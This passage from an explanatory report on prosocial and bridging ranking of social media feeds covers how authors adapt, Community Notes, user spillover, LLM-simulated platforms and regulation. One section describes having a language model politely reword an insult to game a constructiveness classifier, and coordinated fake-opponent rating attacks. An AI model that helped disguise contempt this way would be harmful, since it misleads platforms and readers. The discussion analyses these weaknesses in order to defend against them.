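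*Why Depolarization is Hard* also gives a reason to doubt that repeating a treatment builds up its effect. It reports one experiment with over 5,000 people that tested repeated treatment, and another with 3,500 that tested several treatments at once. Neither approach produced substantially larger or more durable improvements. People may get used to a feed more slowly than to a repeated treatment, because the posts are new every day. Still, it is safer to assume that a prosocial ranker's effect would fade if a company switched back to the old feed.

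## How authors and whole platforms would respond

The field experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of each platform's users. A politician whose insults ranked lower in those feeds still reached everyone else, and so had little reason to write differently. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, authors would adapt, some people would try to game the ranking, and users would see less hostility that they could pass on. These responses could make the effect on polarisation larger than the experiments measured, or cancel it.

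### Writing for the ranking

Facebook's 2018 change, which gave comments and reshares far more weight, is the best-documented case of authors adapting. According to an internal report quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, one Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted from 50% negative posts to 80% because of the new algorithm. The figure is the team's own guess, but a party has little to gain from admitting this.

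Authors might be slower to learn to write courteously than they were to learn to express anger. The closest evidence comes from Community Notes, where X replaced majority voting with bridging in 2022. Bertani and colleagues fitted the algorithm's model month by month and found that the division between the two camps of contributors shrank gradually, as one would expect if people were slowly learning a new rule. The share of notes that the bridging algorithm classified as helpful also rose over the following months. But those contributors knew about the new rule, whereas authors on an ordinary feed have to work out what the ranking favours from how their posts perform.

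Theorists model how creators respond to ranking as a game in which each creator chooses what to make, and how much effort to put in, to win as much exposure as possible. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) assumes that creators can invest in quality or in tricks, and that both raise engagement. Users put up with tricks only in content that is good enough, so creators who use more tricks also have to supply more quality. Data from Twitter fitted this pattern. Oddly, making tricks harder can lower the average quality of what people consume, because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to keep users. Ranking by engagement can also leave users worse off than random recommendations would.

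The model implies that a measure can work well on posts that people wrote without it in mind and badly on posts written to score well on it. Stray and colleagues tested every ranker on posts written without it in mind, so their results may not hold once people start writing to score well.

Platforms can also use authors' ambition to make content more varied. *Performative Recommendation* (2023) shows how a platform could do this by setting different targets for different creators. A single constructiveness score would probably make posts more alike, because many authors would open with a personal story and close with a sincere question.

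Some authors may post less. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) finds that a system designed only to satisfy users can reduce creators' willingness to produce, which eventually reduces users' engagement. The loss would matter more if prolific posters left, because on Bluesky they wrote more constructive posts than other users.

### Polite insults and fake opponents

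The easiest way to cheat a classifier for constructive attributes is to have a language model reword the post. The cheerful insult about sheep clapping for clowns could become "I felt real compassion watching the other party's convention. I grew up with people like this, and I'd sincerely love to understand how they can applaud leaders who think so little of them." The post is still contemptuous, but it now mentions compassion, includes a personal story and states a wish to understand.

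Suppose the rewording raises the constructive average from 0.35 to 0.60 and cuts the persuasion score from 0.40 to 0.20 and the toxicity score from 0.60 to 0.05. The insult's total rises from −0.15 to about 0.48 under the formula that subtracts half of each negative group's score. It would rank above the angry but well-argued post, which scored 0.30.

Older models could already do part of this. In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite toxic sentences from reviews of scientific papers. Its rewrites of reviews that lacked constructive feedback were more polite but no more constructive. In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025), researchers used Qwen-Max to replace abusive words while keeping the emotional tone. Human annotators accepted 482 of its rewrites unchanged and corrected another 1,085. Current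 models would probably need much less correction.

When authors reword posts to rank higher, readers still benefit if they drop the insults and keep the argument. The problem is contempt that remains after the rewording, which a classifier is unlikely to detect unless its training data include polite insults.

Diverse approval resists this attack if it counts real votes, because people dislike being mocked, even politely. But accounts that pose as opponents can still manipulate it. The table shows how each score would probably respond.

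| Score | Politely reworded insult | Fake approval from "opponents" |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive attributes | Rises | Stays the same |
| Diverse approval, from real votes | Rises only if real opponents like the new version | Rises |
| Diverse approval, guessed by a language model | May rise | Stays the same |

The last row describes the ranker that Stray and colleagues tested. It did not use votes, so its scores have the same weakness as a classifier's.

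Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, examined how a coordinated group can fake approval in Community Notes. The group's members build up rating histories that make them look like opponents, then all approve the same note. In simulations with X's published data, fewer than ten such ratings could push as many as 10.7% of below-median notes over the display threshold. The simulations covered only the core algorithm, not X's other safeguards, such as checks for accounts that often rate the same notes.

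Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X, which has since added a defence. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings it asked contributors to give, and withholds the note if the new score differs too much from the original. Attackers can't choose which notes they are asked about, so they need many more accounts. If a platform asked a random 1% of raters about each note, an attack would take about 100 times as many accounts. This defence would be harder to use in a feed, which has to rank far more posts than a platform could ask people to rate.

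Attackers can also keep helpful notes from being published. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's open-source Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 12% of the raters consistently marked down helpful notes, none of the notes the algorithm published were truly helpful. Its filter for raters who depart from the consensus failed because the bad raters had shifted the consensus. Even when all the raters were honest, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. The ratings were simulated and the test left out some of X's safeguards, so these figures don't measure how often the live system fails.

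Even in a feed that counts only likes, and so has no negative votes to abuse, supporters of one party could agree never to like anything from the other, which would amount to a veto under the minimum rule.

A platform could make cheating harder by requiring a post to have a good text score as well as real approval from both sides, since an attacker would then have to fake both. But honest posts would have to pass the same two tests, and a blunt post that opponents respect might fail on its text score.

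### What users pass on

People who see less hostility may spread less of it, which would reduce how much others see. In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people whose feeds hid toxic content wrote less toxic posts themselves, which gives some support for the first step. The experiment had 742 participants, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025).

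A much larger experiment suggests that the response is weak. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok that replaced its personalised ranking with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users, while another 6 million kept the ordinary feed. "Toxic" meant abusive political posts, especially ones that attacked India's Muslim minority. Over a month, people with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer. But they became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, because users who liked such posts sought them out. A survey found no difference in political attitudes.

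Much of the fall in sharing came from people using the platform less. Kalra's model separates this from the influence of what people see, and estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%. If exposure then fell in proportion to sharing, a ranking that cut exposure by 10% would reduce sharing by 1.6%, which would cut exposure by about another 1.6%, then by 0.26%, and so on:

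Total cut ≈ 10% / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 11.9%

On these assumptions, the network adds about a fifth to the direct effect. If the response were 0.5 instead of 0.16, the network would double the direct effect. The experiment didn't test this feedback loop, because people on this platform mostly share posts elsewhere, such as on WhatsApp. Authors' incentives also stayed the same, since only 1% of users had the random feed.

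### Simulated platforms

Researchers can't change a whole platform without its owner's help, so some simulate one. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to simulate 500 users, with backgrounds taken from a survey of American voters. The simulated users shared, liked and commented on news stories for roughly one day in July 2020. The researchers compared three feeds, the third of which used a form of diverse approval.

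| Feed | Toxicity | Comments across party lines | Likes across party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular posts from followed users | 0.09 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Most popular posts from all users | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
| Posts with the most likes from the author's opponents | 0.07 | 67% | 41% |

The percentages are converted from an index that compares contact between the parties with contact within them. The third feed had the most contact between the parties and the least toxicity, which is the combination that advocates of bridging hope for. Some of the extra contact is built in, because a feed that selects posts opponents have liked will attract more likes from opponents. The low toxicity is more interesting, but language models tend to be more polite than people, and these simulated users did not try to work out what the algorithm favoured.

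In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) let the network form during the simulation. Their 500 users, mostly played by GPT-4o-mini, could post, repost and follow each other over 10,000 steps. Each saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts from other accounts. Without intervention, only about 8% of follows crossed party lines, and the most-followed tenth of users had at least three quarters of all followers. More partisan users also attracted slightly more followers.

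The researchers then tried six changes, with five runs of each:

- **Chronological order** spread attention much more evenly but strengthened the link between partisanship and influence.
- **Showing fewer heavily reposted posts** also spread attention, though less.
- **Boosting posts from the other party** did little, because users kept engaging with their own side.
- **Ranking by constructive attributes** raised the share of cross-party links to about 13%. It was the only change that substantially weakened the link between partisanship and engagement.
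- **Hiding follower and repost counts** had little effect on the network.
- **Hiding users' biographies** had little effect either.

Larooij and Törnberg call the fourth change "bridging", but it used Jigsaw's text scores, so it didn't test the diverse approval feed from 2023. They warn that it concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts. That concentration was small, and the most-followed user had fewer followers than without the change (168 against 203). The gain in cross-party links is also uncertain, since one of the five runs without any intervention also reached 13%.

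The researchers who ran the simulation conclude that the problems may lie in the structure of social media, because people repost what provokes them and reposts determine whom others discover and follow. They also treat their results as upper limits on what the changes they tested could achieve. But the four ranking changes affected only half of each feed, while a real platform could rerank the whole feed. The simulation also measured whom users followed, and bridging can succeed without persuading anyone to follow an opponent.

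### How far simulated users can stand in for people

The best test of a simulation is to compare it with an experiment on people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 simulated users feeds with extra news and compared them with people in a YouTube experiment. For each percentage point of news added to the feed, the share of simulated users' engagement that went to news rose by 1.11 to 1.33 points. Among people, the share of viewing that went to news rose by 1.36 points. The results are close, although the two studies measured different behaviour.

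The simulated users were less convincing when the order of posts changed. Moving two news posts to the top produced more than four times as much engagement with news as adding four posts at random positions. In the ordinary feed, the first three of 40 posts received 70% of all engagement. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas the model processes the whole feed as one long text and may give too much weight to the first posts. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of this effect, the most important one for a reranked feed.

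Trivial choices in a simulation's design can also change the results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a game in which simulated players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Writing the same character description as a bullet list instead of a paragraph lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but by about 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2. In their simulated social network, showing users ten posts instead of five raised the share of contact that was between users on the same side from 54.2% to 56.8%. The researchers argue that claims about interventions need the strictest checks. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other models, but did not repeat their tests of the six changes.

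Simulated users may also be too alike. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites critical reviews which found that simulated users drift towards an "average persona". A simulation of average people could miss the few prolific accounts that post much of the toxic political content on real platforms. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg's own review of the field, concludes that researchers haven't dealt adequately with validation.

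For now, simulations are most useful for choosing which designs to test on people and for spotting possible side effects. They could become more useful if the simulated authors adapted to the ranking. *CHASE* (2026) describes a method for this, in which a program ranks documents, identifies what the top-ranked ones have in common, rewrites the others to match, and repeats. Running this loop with a constructiveness score would show how quickly the score stops identifying good posts.

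### Who chooses the values

Someone has to decide whether compassion should count for more than wit, and whether approval from opponents should count at all. People disagree about what makes a good feed, and conservatives have little reason to trust a score that mostly liberal raters helped to create. One answer is to let users decide, as MySky does with adjustable weights. Consent also matters, because a ranking can change how people feel about the other party without most of them noticing, as in Piccardi's experiment.

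But Ovadya's objection, that outrage still attracts views from everyone who hasn't chosen a calmer feed, holds until many people have chosen one. Suppose an insult gains an author 20% more views in ordinary feeds and loses half the views in prosocial ones. If 5% of readers have a prosocial feed, the insult still increases total views by 16.5% (0.95 × 20% − 0.05 × 50%). The increase disappears only when about 29% of readers have a prosocial feed. Few people use the controls that platforms already offer, so reaching that share would probably require making the prosocial feed the default.

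Prosocial or bridging ranking that is on by default would reach everyone, including people who enjoy hostile posts, and users could still switch it off. The objection is that a default gives power over public debate to a few executives, who don't have to explain their choice or keep to it. Publishing the ranking weights and letting outsiders test the effects would reduce this problem but not remove it.

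Companies also have a commercial reason to refuse prosocial ranking. When Kalra's experiment gave users a random feed, time spent on the platform fell by 35%, and the most affected users moved to other apps. A random feed is much cruder than a prosocial one, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also found that people moved to other platforms when an extension hid toxic posts. A company that acts alone may therefore lose users to competitors, and the hostility may move with them.

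Weyl and colleagues propose changing how platforms are funded. Communities and individuals would pay subscriptions to give more weight to content they value, including posts that bridge their own internal divisions, and the creators of that content would earn money or greater visibility. New and underserved communities would get subsidies, since rich groups could otherwise buy most of the influence. The idea might suit LinkedIn, which already sells services to organisations, better than a platform whose users expect everything to be free.

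Regulation could bind all competing platforms at once. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to civic debate, and give approved researchers access to data. The Act doesn't require platforms to rank posts by constructiveness or diverse approval, and a chronological feed can satisfy the rule on profiling.

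Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, recommends similar transparency and research-access duties elsewhere, but not laws that prescribe what an algorithm should show. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, show the danger of such laws. The rules let users switch off personalised recommendations, but also require companies to promote "mainstream" values, which gives the state a say in what ranks highly.

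American law makes it unlikely that platforms will be required to use prosocial ranking. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts under its own standards as protected speech. It left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A company that chose to rank by constructiveness would therefore have a strong claim to protection, and a law forcing it to do so would face a serious constitutional challenge.
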